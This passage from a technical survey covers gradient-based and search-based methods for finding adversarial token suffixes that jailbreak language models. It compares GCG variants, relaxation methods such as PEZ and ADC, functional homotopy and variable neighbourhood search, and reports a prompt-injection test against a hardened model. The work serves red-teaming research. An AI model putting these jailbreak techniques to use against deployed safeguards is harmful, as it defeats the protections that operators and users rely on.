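| From −1 to 1 | −5.6 | −1.6 |

A search that starts at 1 and follows the predictions moves to −1, because that swap has the larger predicted fall in loss, but the loss actually rises from 0.36 to 1.96. From −1, the move back to 1 has the largest predicted fall, so the search alternates between these two tokens and never reaches 0, which has the lowest loss. A search that tests both swaps from 1 moves to 0 immediately.

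In this example, the prediction error is the square of the distance moved, so it is 1 for a move to the neighbouring token and 4 for a move to the far one. Distant tokens tend to have the largest predicted effects, but their predictions are also the least reliable, so the shortlist has to be fairly long. If it held only one token, that token would be −1, and testing it would reveal the error but leave no other token to try.

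Another remedy, which Jones and colleagues use in their audits, is to average the gradient over several possible tokens at a position. Here the average slope over the three tokens is −0.8. This correctly ranks 0 ahead of −1, but wrongly implies that both swaps from 1 would raise the loss. The method still tests its shortlist on the model, and it computes more gradients per step.

Su and colleagues measured how accurate the predictions are on a real retriever. The gradient identified the best swap 9 per cent of the time and came within the top ten 58 per cent of the time. A random guess among tens of thousands of tokens would almost never find the best one, so the gradient is very informative. But a search that always made the swap the gradient ranked first would usually miss the best one. The predictions may be better or worse for large language models, whose loss depends on a longer computation.

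### A comparison of fourteen methods

Many variants of GCG now exist, but most of the papers that introduced them used different models, targets and budgets, so their results are hard to compare. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested 14 methods under the same conditions on four models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 8 to 26 billion parameters. Each method searched for 20 tokens that, placed after a harmful instruction, made the model likely to begin its answer with a set affirmative sentence. Each method attacked 15 instructions from three random starting points on each model, for a total of 180 runs. A run could use up to $3 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, about as many as one original GCG run.

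For each combination of model, instruction and starting point, the methods were ranked from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss they reached, and each method's ranks were then averaged. Two methods differ significantly if their mean ranks are more than 1.48 apart, a threshold known as the critical difference.

| Method | How it chooses swaps to test | Tests per step | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient, with changes to GCG's sampling | 128 | about 3 |
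| MAC | Gradient combined with those of earlier steps | 256 | about 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient | 512 | about 4.5 |
| RAL | Random numbers in place of PAL's gradient | 32 | about 5 |
| HotFlip | Makes the swap with the best prediction, untested | 0 | last |

HotFlip was significantly worse than every other method, as one would expect if untested predictions often lead to bad swaps. PAL was significantly better than GCG, but MAC was not. Ben-Tov and Sharif also combined PAL's settings with MAC's averaging of gradients. In the enlarged comparison of 15 methods, this combination had the best mean rank (3.26, compared with 3.49 for PAL), but the difference was well within the margin of error.

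The order of the methods changed little on other measures. When a separate model judged how harmful the answers were, the order by judged success had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the order by loss, where 1 would mean identical orders. This correlation compares averages for whole methods, so a low loss on one instruction may still come with a harmless answer. The prompt template around the free tokens can also affect success more than the choice of search method. On four models that convert text into vectors for retrieval, the correlation with the original order was 0.94, and PAL, MAC and GCG again came first.

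The significance test overstates the evidence that PAL beats GCG. It treats the 180 runs as separate tasks, but each instruction appears in 12 of them. If only the 60 pairs of model and instruction counted as independent, the same formula would give a critical difference of about 2.6, larger than PAL's lead over GCG. Ben-Tov and Sharif also used mostly published settings and did not tune them for each model. MAC and PAL test fewer swaps per step than GCG, so they can take more steps within the budget, which alone might explain their lead. All the targets were natural sentences, and the ranking might differ for other targets, such as random tokens.

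### How much the gradient contributes

The gap of about half a rank between GCG and RAL is too small to be significant. It may understate how much the gradient contributes, because RAL can take about 16 times as many steps with the same budget. According to the benchmark's appendix, RAL tests 32 swaps per step and GCG tests 512.

Testing fewer swaps per step can help whether or not the search uses a gradient, because extra tests in the same step bring diminishing returns. If the effects of random swaps followed a bell curve centred on zero, the best of 512 would improve the loss by only about 1.5 times as much as the best of 32. A search could therefore gain more from 16 steps that test 32 swaps each than from one step that tests 512. This advantage shrinks later in the search, when nearly all swaps are harmful and a batch of 32 often contains no improvement.

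Results at lower budgets fit this explanation. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the ranking with a thirtieth of the budget, which leaves GCG about 17 steps, too few to change each of the 20 tokens once. At lower budgets, methods that build the text one token at a time with beam search ranked higher than at the full budget, but still below PAL, RAL and MAC. GCG is not among the methods that stayed ahead, so it had probably fallen behind the beam-search methods.

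Comparing RAL with PAL is a better test of the gradient than comparing it with GCG, because RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient. PAL ranked about two places above RAL, more than the critical difference, so the gradient probably helps. But PAL also tests four times as many swaps per step. The benchmark doesn't run the same method with and without the gradient at several batch sizes, which would isolate the gradient's effect. Ranks also don't show how far apart the losses were.

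For language models, it seems most likely that the gradient reduces the number of tests needed but the search can work without it. The gradient is still worth using if the tester has the weights, because computing it takes around 1 per cent of the arithmetic in a GCG step with 512 tests.

### Cheaper steps

A more efficient implementation can save as much time as a new algorithm. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their implementation of GCG with an existing one at identical settings. The two reached similar losses on Gemma 3 12B, but the newer one took about 60 minutes per run and the older one about 149.

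Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, tried to remove backpropagation from the search. They fitted a linear formula that estimates the gradient from the internal vectors that the model already computes at one of its middle layers when it runs. Their version of GCG uses this estimate to make the shortlists and still chooses the swap by its true loss.

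The new version was tested on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for checking whether models refuse. Its success rates were close to those of ordinary GCG: 50.9 per cent compared with 49.4 on a Qwen 2.5 model, 19.4 with 17.2 on Llama 2, and 4.4 with 5.0 on a Qwen 3 model. On HarmBench and a second benchmark, it completed about 1.5 to 3 times as many searches per second as ordinary GCG. It found 2 to 2.4 times as many successful inputs per second wherever either method succeeded. The paper also reports a 532 per cent increase in speed, but only for attacks that alter embeddings directly and produce no usable text.

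The savings may not carry over to other settings. Removing backpropagation can make a search 1.5 to 3 times as fast only if backpropagation took up between a third and two-thirds of the running time. But Zou and colleagues describe the tests as by far the largest part of the computation in GCG, so a search with many tests per step would probably gain much less.

Fitting the formula also takes computation. Ciosek and colleagues used 16,640 example inputs for HarmBench, each of which needs an exact gradient. An ordinary search in their experiments used 25 gradients, one per step. By that count, the formula saves gradients overall only after about 670 searches, and the test set had 320 requests. Computing the training gradients in large batches would lower the number of searches needed, but the formula may need refitting whenever the model or the type of request changes.

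The similar success rates suggest that a rough gradient is good enough when the search tests its proposals. They don't show that the estimated gradient was useful, because Ciosek and colleagues did not try random proposals followed by true tests, which is how RAL works. Their random baseline draws a single suffix and doesn't try to improve it. It succeeded on 5.9 per cent of the HarmBench requests with Qwen 2.5 and 8.1 per cent with Llama 2, so searching clearly helped, but the tests alone might explain much of the improvement.

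## Continuous relaxation and where it breaks down

GCG uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, but its input always consists of real tokens. Continuous relaxation drops this restriction, so the search can take small gradient steps through blends of tokens or points between token vectors. It then has to convert the result back to text, which usually raises the loss. This increase is called the rounding gap. Relaxation methods differ mainly in when they convert and how they keep the gap small.

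### A failure that no token can trigger

The three-token example used earlier for GCG shows the problem. Each embedding is a single number $e$, the tokens lie at −1, 0 and 1, and the loss is $(e - 0.4)^2$. Suppose an input counts as a failure if its loss is below 0.1.

| Input | Loss | Failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed optimum, 0.4 | 0 | Yes |
| Token at 0 | 0.16 | No |
| Token at 1 | 0.36 | No |
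| Token at −1 | 1.96 | No |

The relaxed search finds a perfect solution, and the model does fail on it, but nobody could type that input. The rounding gap is 0.16. A better rounding method would not help, because none of the three tokens makes the model fail.

Relaxation depends on good blends lying near good tokens. In this example the nearest token is still the best one available, but when embeddings have more dimensions it may not be. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, $a$ and $b$, the loss is $100a^2 + b^2$, and the only tokens lie at (0.2, 0) and (0, 1). The relaxed optimum is (0, 0). The first token is five times closer to it than the second but has a higher loss, 4 compared with 1. The nearest token can be worse because distance weights all directions equally, even when the loss is far more sensitive to some than to others.

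In a real model, the relaxed search also has much more freedom than a text search. With 20 positions in the smallest Llama 3 model, it can adjust 81,920 numbers, while a choice of 20 tokens from the vocabulary carries only about 340 bits. A very low relaxed loss is therefore not surprising, and it is weak evidence that any text would do as well. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier evidence that replacing well-trained vectors with their nearest tokens makes them perform much worse.

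### Free vectors and weighted blends

The simplest relaxation ignores the vocabulary during the search. It treats the $n$ input vectors as a table $P$ of free numbers and moves them against the gradient with step size $\gamma$:

$$P \leftarrow P - \gamma \, \nabla_P L(P).$$

Wen and colleagues call such vectors a soft prompt, and a prompt made of real tokens a hard prompt.

A weighted blend stays closer to the vocabulary. Each position $i$ has a weight $w_{i,v}$ for every token $v$. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1, and the model reads the vector

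$$e(w_i) = \sum_v w_{i,v} E_v ,$$

where $E_v$ is the embedding of token $v$. If the loss in the example were $(e - 3)^2$, free movement would end at 3, far from every token, while a blend could go no further than 1, which is a token.

A blend can be rounded to the token with the most weight or to the token with the nearest vector, and the results may differ. In the original example, a blend of 70 per cent of the token at 1 and 30 per cent of the token at −1 gives 0.4, so its loss is 0. Rounding to the token with the most weight gives 1, with a loss of 0.36. Rounding to the nearest vector gives 0, with a loss of 0.16, although the blend contains none of that token.

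### Sampling tokens with GBDA

In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) search for a distribution of texts instead of a single text. Their method, GBDA, keeps a table of scores $\Theta$, which a softmax turns into a probability for every token at each position. It searches for scores that give texts drawn at random from these probabilities a low average loss.

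This average has no rounding gap. With one position, it is a weighted average of the losses of real tokens, so it can't be lower than the smallest of those losses. The same argument works for longer texts, one position at a time, because GBDA draws the tokens independently. In the example, drawing the token at 0 with probability 0.6 and the token at 1 with probability 0.4 gives an average loss of 0.24, which is worse than always choosing the token at 0.

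The gap returns because a randomly drawn token does not change smoothly when the scores change, so GBDA can't follow the gradient of this average directly. It replaces each draw with a Gumbel-softmax sample, a random blend with the weights

$$w_{i,v} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((\Theta_{i,u} + g_{i,u})/T\big)} ,$$

where $g_{i,v}$ is random noise from a fixed distribution and the temperature $T$ controls how even the blend is. If two tokens have equal scores and the noise favours one of them by 1, that token receives 73 per cent of the weight at $T = 1$ and over 99.99 per cent at $T = 0.1$.

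GBDA assumes that the model's output on an average of tokens is close to its average output over those tokens. In the example, a fixed blend of 60 per cent of 0 and 40 per cent of 1 has a loss of 0, while the weighted average of the two tokens' losses is 0.24. For a squared loss like this one, the difference is the variance of the token values, so it disappears only when one token has all the weight. A low temperature shrinks the difference by bringing the samples close to real tokens. But then a small change in the scores hardly alters most samples, so the gradient is a poor guide to which tokens to choose.

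Guo and colleagues acknowledge that even after the search has minimised the smooth loss, some sampled texts may not make the model fail. They therefore draw several texts and test each on the model. The smooth loss also lets them add penalties for unnatural wording and changes in meaning, and the search follows the gradient of the total.

The method worked well on classifiers. It reduced BERT's accuracy on news topics from 95.1 to 2.5 per cent and on IMDB film reviews from 93.0 to 3.0 per cent. An earlier word-swapping attack had left accuracy on the news task at about 10.6 per cent. Classifiers suit this approach because many altered texts can change a label, so a few draws from a roughly correct distribution will often include one that works.

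### Rounding at every step with PEZ

A search can also round after every step, which keeps it close to real text, but it then easily gets stuck. Suppose the search in the example starts at the token at 1, where the slope is 1.2. With a step size of 0.1, it moves to 0.88, rounds back to 1, and repeats this forever. With a step size of 1, it moves to −0.2 and rounds to 0, then moves to 0.8 and rounds to 1, and keeps alternating between the two tokens. With a step size of 0.5, it reaches 0 and stays there. Wen and colleagues describe the same stagnation in earlier methods for text, which needed extensive tuning to avoid it.

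Their own method, PEZ, keeps an unrounded copy $P$ of the vectors. It computes the gradient at the nearest real tokens but applies the step to the unrounded copy:

$$P' = \mathrm{Proj}(P), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \gamma \, \nabla_{P'} L(P'),$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}$ replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding. Small steps now add up. With a step size of 0.1, the copy goes from 1 to 0.88, 0.76, 0.64, 0.52 and 0.40, and after the fifth step the nearest token is 0. The idea comes from training networks with binary weights, where methods that keep a continuous copy of the weights gave higher accuracy than methods that round them after each step.

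In this example, PEZ keeps switching between tokens 0 and 1. At 0 the slope is −0.8, so the copy moves up to 0.48 and then 0.56, where the nearest token is 1 again. A version that returns its last input may therefore return the worse token. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), a comparison of search methods, uses a safer version that runs PEZ for 3,000 steps and returns the best prompt found.

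PEZ relies on two further assumptions. The first is that the nearest vector is the best replacement, which the two-number example contradicts. The second is that the gradient at one token is a guide to the loss at another. GCG relies on the same assumption, which makes its predictions unreliable unless they are tested.

Wen and colleagues designed PEZ for a task that tolerates more error: finding a prompt that makes an image generator reproduce the content of a given picture. The search uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. On one collection of images, PEZ reached an average similarity of 0.697 with eight tokens. A tool that combines automatic captions with a large bank of keywords reached 0.707 with about 77 tokens. PEZ's prompts mixed nonsense with useful words, such as "milkyway" and "campfire" for a picture of both.

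*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses a similar method to find errors in a harmless task. GPT-2 Small is given three words and the first two letters of their acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", and should supply the third letter. The search changed only the third word, choosing from single-token nouns. Among the 1,000 failures it collected, third words beginning with A were about six times as common as in the original data, and those beginning with S about three times as common. The paper traces these errors largely to one component of the network that tends to predict Q.

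Because only one word varies, a tester could run the model on every allowed noun. This would take more runs but would give the true error rate for each letter, which a gradient search can distort by visiting some words more often than others. Gradient search would be more useful when several words vary, because trying every combination is then infeasible.

### Limiting how many tokens a blend contains

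A search can start with unrestricted blends of tokens and gradually force each blend towards a single token, instead of rounding at once. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) does this by limiting how evenly a blend can spread its weight. The method is known as PGD.

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the basic loop, which in simplified form is

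$$W \leftarrow \Pi\big(W - \alpha \nabla_W L(W)\big), \qquad x = d(W),$$

where $W$ holds the weights, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\Pi$ restores the constraints and $d$ converts the blend to tokens. After each step, the method measures the loss again on the real tokens $x$ and remembers the best input so far. The rounding gap can therefore waste steps but can't pass off a blend as a working text.

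Part of $\Pi$ returns the weights to the nearest values that are zero or more and add up to 1. If a gradient step gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.5 and −0.1, the nearest allowed weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. This removes weak tokens completely, which a softmax never does. The other part limits the Tsallis entropy,

$$S_q(w) = \frac{1}{q - 1}\Big(1 - \sum_v w_v^q\Big).$$

With $q = 2$, the entropy is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. It is 0 for a single token and 0.5 for an even blend of two. If a blend exceeds the limit, the method pushes its weights further apart, and it tightens the limit early in the search. In the example, a tighter limit steadily removes the false success. The table gives the best blend of the tokens at 0 and 1 under each limit.

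| Entropy limit | Weight on 0 | Weight on 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.16 |

Gradual tightening helps because the other positions can adjust as one approaches a token. Suppose the loss is $(e_1 + e_2 - 0.4)^2$, the first position has tokens at 0 and 1, and the second has tokens at 0.1 and 0.5. A relaxed search might stop at 0.3 and 0.1, with a loss of 0. Rounding both positions at once gives 0 and 0.1, with a loss of 0.09. If the first position settles at 0 while the second can still move, the second moves towards 0.4 and then rounds to 0.5, with a loss of 0.01.

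Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, limit the number of tokens in a blend instead of its entropy. Their method, ADC, starts with dense weights, which spread over many tokens, and moves to sparse weights, which are zero for all but a few. One can write the constraint as

$$\text{number of tokens with } w_{i,v} > 0 \;\le\; s ,$$

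with $s$ falling towards 1. When $s$ reaches 1, every position holds a single token and there is nothing left to round. The search can still end at a poor input, because a blend that looked promising early on may lead it towards the wrong tokens.

### Converting tokens to text and back

Even a sequence of real tokens may not be a usable input. Suppose a search chooses the token "foot" followed by "ball". The user can only send the text "football", which the tokenizer may encode as a single token. The model then receives a different input from the one the search tested, and the loss on that input may be much higher.

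Unlike GCG, a relaxed search can check for this only after rounding, because a blend of tokens doesn't correspond to any text. García-Carrasco and colleagues faced a related problem. Their method changes each token independently, so it could turn a two-token word into something meaningless. They avoided this by using only single-token words.

### Relaxation on random targets

*Claudini* compares 33 published methods and shows how much the form of relaxation matters. Each method searched for a 15-token suffix that would make a model produce ten random tokens, with no other text in the prompt. Each search could use up to $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, and the tests covered five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Because the targets are random, a method can't succeed by exploiting their meaning. The task should be possible in principle, since 15 tokens leave room for an instruction to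 repeat the target.

The paper's AI agent studied these methods, then developed its own on the first three models in the table. I-GCG is an improved version of GCG. The tuned version uses settings that an automatic program chose in 100 trials on Qwen 2.5. The figures are mean losses on targets that neither the agent nor the tuning program had access to.

| Search method | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 2 | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Mean |
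|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Agent's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

GBDA and PEZ had mean losses of just over 11. These losses appear to be averages per target token, because totals this low over ten random tokens would be implausible for the weaker methods. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.4 with Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 11.8 with Llama 3's 128,000. So on average, GBDA and PEZ made the target about as likely as picking tokens at random would.

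PGD and ADC did about as well as GCG on average, with differences of a few hundredths, far smaller than the variation between targets. ADC was much better than GCG on Gemma 2 and much worse on Llama 2. The best untuned published method, another version of I-GCG, had a mean loss of 3.23.

The two best methods, versions 53 and 82, both had a mean loss of 1.85. Version 82 merges two variants of ADC and scales down part of the gradient inside the network. Its advantage carried over to the two models that the agent had not used during development, where its losses were 1.41 and 0.77. On Llama 2, however, it did worse than GCG, and a tuned version of GCG had the lowest loss of any method, at 3.05.

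The agent's failed attempts suggest that the details of sparsity control matter a lot. On the training targets for Qwen 2.5, its first combination of ADC with the scaled gradient already had a loss below 1.41. The loss was 12.1 when the agent set each position's sparsity from its entropy instead of using ADC's usual rule. Another version gave the model rounded tokens but updated the weights as if no rounding had happened, much as PEZ does with vectors, and its loss was 11.9. The agent tried each of these changes only once, so they might have worked with better settings.

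Relaxation settings that work well on one model may also work poorly on another. Tuning ADC on Qwen 2.5 lowered its loss on that model from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised its loss on Llama 2 from 6.63 to 10.89. ADC's mean loss over the five models rose from 4.47 to 6.03, whereas the same kind of tuning lowered GCG's from 4.43 to 3.26.

The comparison puts some methods at a disadvantage. *Claudini* removes parts designed for jailbreaks, such as rewards from a judge, and warns that a method that ranks poorly may still work well in its original setting. GBDA was built for classifiers and PEZ for image prompts, where many different inputs are good enough. The search could also use any token in the suffix, so some low-loss suffixes might change when converted to text and back to tokens.

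Still, GBDA and PEZ also trailed most of the methods that Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked on natural sentences. In a separate test, version 82 attacked a 70-billion-parameter model trained to ignore instructions planted in its input. Across 50 harmless instructions, it made the model output the word "Hacked" every time, while the best tuned published method succeeded in 82 per cent of cases. Version 82's advantage seems to come mainly from the agent's changes to ADC, though the agent also added ways to escape when a search stalls. Together, the results suggest that simple relaxation fails on demanding language-model targets, but relaxation with well-controlled sparsity can match token swaps and sometimes beat them.

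### Smoothing the model instead of the input

Because discrete inputs can't change gradually, *Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) gradually changes the model's parameters instead. This turns one hard search into a series of easier ones, without using blended inputs.

Suppose a tester wants a suffix that makes a model answer an English question in German. The tester starts with an arbitrary suffix $x_t$ and fine-tunes a copy of the model until it answers in German anyway, saving the parameters along the way as $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_t$. Here $p_0$ is the original model and $p_t$ the most altered one. The search then works backwards:

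$$x_i = \text{result of searching for a low } L(p_i, x), \text{ starting from } x_{i+1}, \qquad i = t-1, \dots, 0.$$

Neighbouring versions of the model are similar, so a suffix that works on one should nearly work on the next. The final suffix $x_0$ has to work on the original model. Every input consists of real tokens, so there is no rounding gap.

This can help in the earlier example of two-word film reviews, where descent by single swaps got stuck at "good film". Suppose an intermediate version of the model gives "good film" a loss of 4, "fine film" 3, "good plot" 6 and "fine plot" 1. Descent now goes from "good film" to "fine film" and then to "fine plot", which is also the best input for the original model. With a different path of parameters, descent might still get stuck, so the method is not guaranteed to succeed.

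Wang and colleagues tested the method on 200 harmful requests, using another model to judge whether the answers complied. At each saved version, the search tries random replacements at one position and keeps the best. The table compares the method's success rates after 500 and 1,000 iterations with those of GCG and of the same random search run only on the original model.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, 500 | Llama 3 8B, 1,000 | Llama 2 7B, 500 | Llama 2 7B, 1,000 |
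|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random swaps | 33.5% | 47.0% | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 59.0% | 53.5% | 63.5% |
| Functional homotopy | 46.0% | 76.5% | 86.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison between functional homotopy and random swaps is the most informative, because both use the same search and only the sequence of models differs. On Llama 2, functional homotopy raised the success rate from 37.5 to 99.5 per cent. On Llama 3, the benefit appeared mostly after the first 500 iterations. Two less resistant models gave no useful comparison, because random swaps, GCG and functional homotopy all succeeded at least 98.5 per cent of the time.

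The iteration counts leave out the fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model once on the whole set of test requests and reused the saved versions across 200 searches. A tester with only one request would have to do the fine-tuning for a single search. The tester also needs the model's weights, even though the search over tokens uses no gradients.

Wang and colleagues chose this approach partly because they doubt that a gradient stays accurate when one token is swapped for another. For 20 requests and four positions in each, they ran the model on every token in the vocabulary and compared the true ranking of the tokens with the ranking the gradient predicted. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was between 0.503 and 0.517, while random rankings scored about 0.50. They conclude that gradients are only marginally better than random choice. For images, they cite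 scores above 0.90.

This test probably understates how useful the gradient is. The measure compares the top parts of two rankings at every depth. A random ranking of 32,000 tokens can score 0.50 only if the measure weights all depths similarly, so good agreement among the first few hundred tokens would barely change the score. But GCG draws its proposals only from the top of the ranking. The top can be informative even if the rest is close to random, as Su and colleagues' results on a retriever suggest.

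The success rates support this reading. A GCG iteration took 85 per cent longer than a random one in these experiments, so 500 GCG iterations took about as long as 900 random ones. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded 44.5 per cent of the time after 500 iterations, close to random search's 47.0 per cent after 1,000. GCG did clearly better on Llama 2, with 53.5 per cent compared with 37.5.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the general search problem is NP-hard, because even a two-layer network can encode a difficult logic puzzle. The proof covers only worst-case networks, so it does not show that searches on trained language models are that hard.

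### What attacks in embedding space show

Some testers skip the conversion to text and feed the optimised vectors directly into the model. A successful attack shows that the model can produce the unwanted output when given the right vectors. This is a practical risk for models with public weights, because anyone who runs one can supply vectors instead of text. A service that accepts only text is not exposed in the same way.

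A successful attack in embedding space doesn't show that any text has the same effect. In the three-token example, the model fails on the vector 0.4 but works on every token. Because free vectors have so many more adjustable numbers, such attacks may succeed on nearly every model. If so, they can't show which models are more vulnerable to text.

Vectors optimised on one system may not work well even on a closely related one. Wen and colleagues optimised eight free vectors with CLIP and passed them to an image generator that uses the same text encoder. The resulting images had an average similarity of 0.408 to the originals, compared with 0.697 for PEZ's eight real tokens. The free vectors probably fitted quirks of the scoring model that the generator does not share. Vectors also can't be moved to a model whose embeddings have a different length, whereas text can.

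A failed attack in embedding space could in principle be more informative. Every text is also a sequence of vectors, so

$$\min_{\text{vectors } P} L(P) \;\le\; \min_{\text{texts } x} L(x).$$

A proof that no vectors bring the loss below the threshold would also rule out every text of the same length. Gradient descent can't provide this proof, because it may stop at a local optimum. A failed attack using vectors therefore only suggests that text attacks will be difficult, and it is weak evidence if the tester tried few starting points or step sizes.

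## Variable neighbourhood search

Searches that swap tokens and searches that move through blends can both stop at a local optimum even when a failure input is only a few coordinated changes away. Variable neighbourhood search (VNS) is a general optimisation method for escaping such points. It makes a random change, called a shake, then descends again. If the result is no better, it makes the next shake larger.

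*Variable neighborhood search* (Mladenović and Hansen, 1997) presented variable neighbourhood search (VNS) as a simple scheme that can use any descent algorithm. Mladenović and Hansen tested it on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. In the 1990s, the usual response to a local optimum was to start again from a random point, according to *Variable Neighborhood Search* (Brimberg, Salhi and colleagues, 2023). VNS instead stays near the best solution found so far, so it keeps many of that solution's features.

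### The algorithm

Let $N_k(x)$ be the set of texts that differ from $x$ in $k$ words, and let $k_{\max}$ be the largest number of words the tester allows a shake to change. The basic method works as follows.

1. Descend from the starting text to a local optimum $x$, and set $k = 1$.
2. Shake: pick a text $x'$ at random from $N_k(x)$.
3. Descend from $x'$ to a local optimum $x''$.
4. If $L(x'') < L(x)$, replace $x$ with $x''$ and set $k$ back to 1.
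5. Otherwise keep $x$ and increase $k$ by 1. If $k$ is now larger than $k_{\max}$, set it back to 1.
6. Return to step 2 until the search finds a failure or the budget runs out.

The neighbourhoods are usually nested, each containing the one before. For text, $N_k$ would then contain every version with at most $k$ changed words. Changing exactly $k$ words has nearly the same effect and makes the probabilities easier to calculate.

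In the earlier three-word example, the classifier fails only when all three words are swapped, and the original text is a local optimum with a margin of 1.0. A one-word shake raises the margin to 1.5, and descent restores the original word, so $k$ becomes 2. A two-word shake then raises the margin to 2.0, a change that descent would have rejected. From there, swapping the remaining word lowers the margin to −1.0, and the classifier fails.

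*Variable neighborhood search* (Hansen, Mladenović and colleagues, 2009) explains that the shake is random because a fixed rule could make the search cycle. The paper's pseudocode leaves the inner loop as soon as $k$ equals $k_{\max}$, so code that follows it exactly never uses the largest shake. The version in Brimberg and colleagues' review does use it.

### Basic, reduced and general forms

The main variants differ in whether they shake and how they descend.

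| Version | Random shake | Descent |
|---|---|---|
| Basic VNS | Yes | In one neighbourhood |
| Reduced VNS | Yes | None |
| Variable neighbourhood descent | No | In several neighbourhoods, usually smallest first |
| General VNS | Yes | In several neighbourhoods, usually smallest first |

Variable neighbourhood descent is deterministic. It checks all single swaps first, then all pairs if no single swap helps, then all triples if no pair helps. After any improvement it goes back to single swaps. In the three-word text, it would test the 6 single swaps and the 12 pairs, and the first triple it tried would make the model fail, after 19 queries in total. The final text is a local optimum for every neighbourhood on the list. However, the number of queries grows quickly, and Hansen and Mladenović (2003), in *A Tutorial on Variable Neighborhood Search*, warn that moves which change three or more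 components can make the method slower than an exact algorithm on small and medium problems.

Reduced VNS compares the shaken text with the current one without running descent first. It suits problems where descent takes a lot of computation. Hansen and colleagues report that on the p-median problem, which asks where to place a fixed number of facilities, reduced VNS found equally good solutions 20 to 40 times faster than a well-known descent method. They also note that the best $k_{\max}$ for reduced VNS is often 2 or 3.

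General VNS replaces the ordinary descent with variable neighbourhood descent. The shakes can use different neighbourhoods from the descent, so a text search could shake by replacing words and then descend by replacing and reordering them.

### Do the assumptions hold for text?

Hansen and colleagues base VNS on three observations, one of which is that a local optimum for one neighbourhood need not be a local optimum for another. This holds for text, as the two-word film review "good film" showed.

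Another observation behind variable neighbourhood search is that the best solution overall is a local optimum for every neighbourhood. This is also true for text, because no input has a lower loss than the best one. But it matters less to a tester who will accept any failure and can't check the larger neighbourhoods in full.

The remaining observation is that local optima tend to lie fairly close to each other. Hansen and colleagues describe this as an empirical observation about "many problems", so it may not hold for text. Brimberg and colleagues use it to explain why VNS has repeatedly done better than random restarts, but call for research into whether it is valid. If it were false for a particular model, a small shake would have no special advantage over a random restart.

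For text, whether local optima are close together also depends on how the tester measures distance. If a search inserts one token at the start of a 20-token input and removes the last one, the new input may differ from the original at all 20 positions, but it is only two edits away when the tester counts insertions and deletions. Similarly, a paraphrase can change most of the words and keep the meaning.

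The evidence from related searches is mixed. In Verwer and colleagues' malware test, restarts worked better than random jumps, which suggests that many failures were not near the first stopping point, although the restarts also had better information about where to begin. For text, *Beyond Magic Words* (2025) notes that small rewordings of a prompt can change whether it works. The loss is therefore uneven at short distances, but this doesn't show whether the best inputs lie near each other.

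There is a version of VNS for problems whose good solutions form clusters far apart. Skewed VNS accepts a slightly worse solution if it is far enough away, using the rule

$$L(x'') - \alpha\, d(x, x'') < L(x),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two solutions and $\alpha$ sets how much extra loss the search tolerates per unit of distance. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a text with a loss of 1.3 that differs in five words could replace one with a loss of 1.0, because $1.3 - 0.5 = 0.8$. The tester has to find a suitable $\alpha$ by experiment. If it is too large, the search keeps leaving good regions before exploring them.

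### When the three words are among many others

VNS solves the three-word text easily because any two-word shake hits two of the right words. Suppose the text has $n$ swappable words, each with one synonym, and only three of them have the joint effect. Every swap still adds 0.5 to the margin. If a shake of $s$ words includes at least two of the three, descent by the best single change completes the set. Otherwise it undoes the shake. The chance of success is therefore

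$$\frac{3\binom{n-3}{s-2} + \binom{n-3}{s-3}}{\binom{n}{s}} .$$

| Words shaken | Success with 6 words | Success with 30 words | Queries if the shake fails, 30 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 61 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.7% | 91 |
| 3 | 50% | 2.0% | 121 |
| 4 | 80% | 3.9% | 151 |

A failed four-word shake takes about 150 queries because descent restores the four words one at a time, testing all 30 single changes in each round, and needs a fifth round to confirm that nothing else helps. Finding the failure takes about 25 such shakes on average, or 3,800 queries. Trying every set of three words takes only slightly more, 4,060 queries, and a tester who tries them one by one and stops at the first failure would typically find it about halfway through. The shakes therefore take almost twice as many queries on average.

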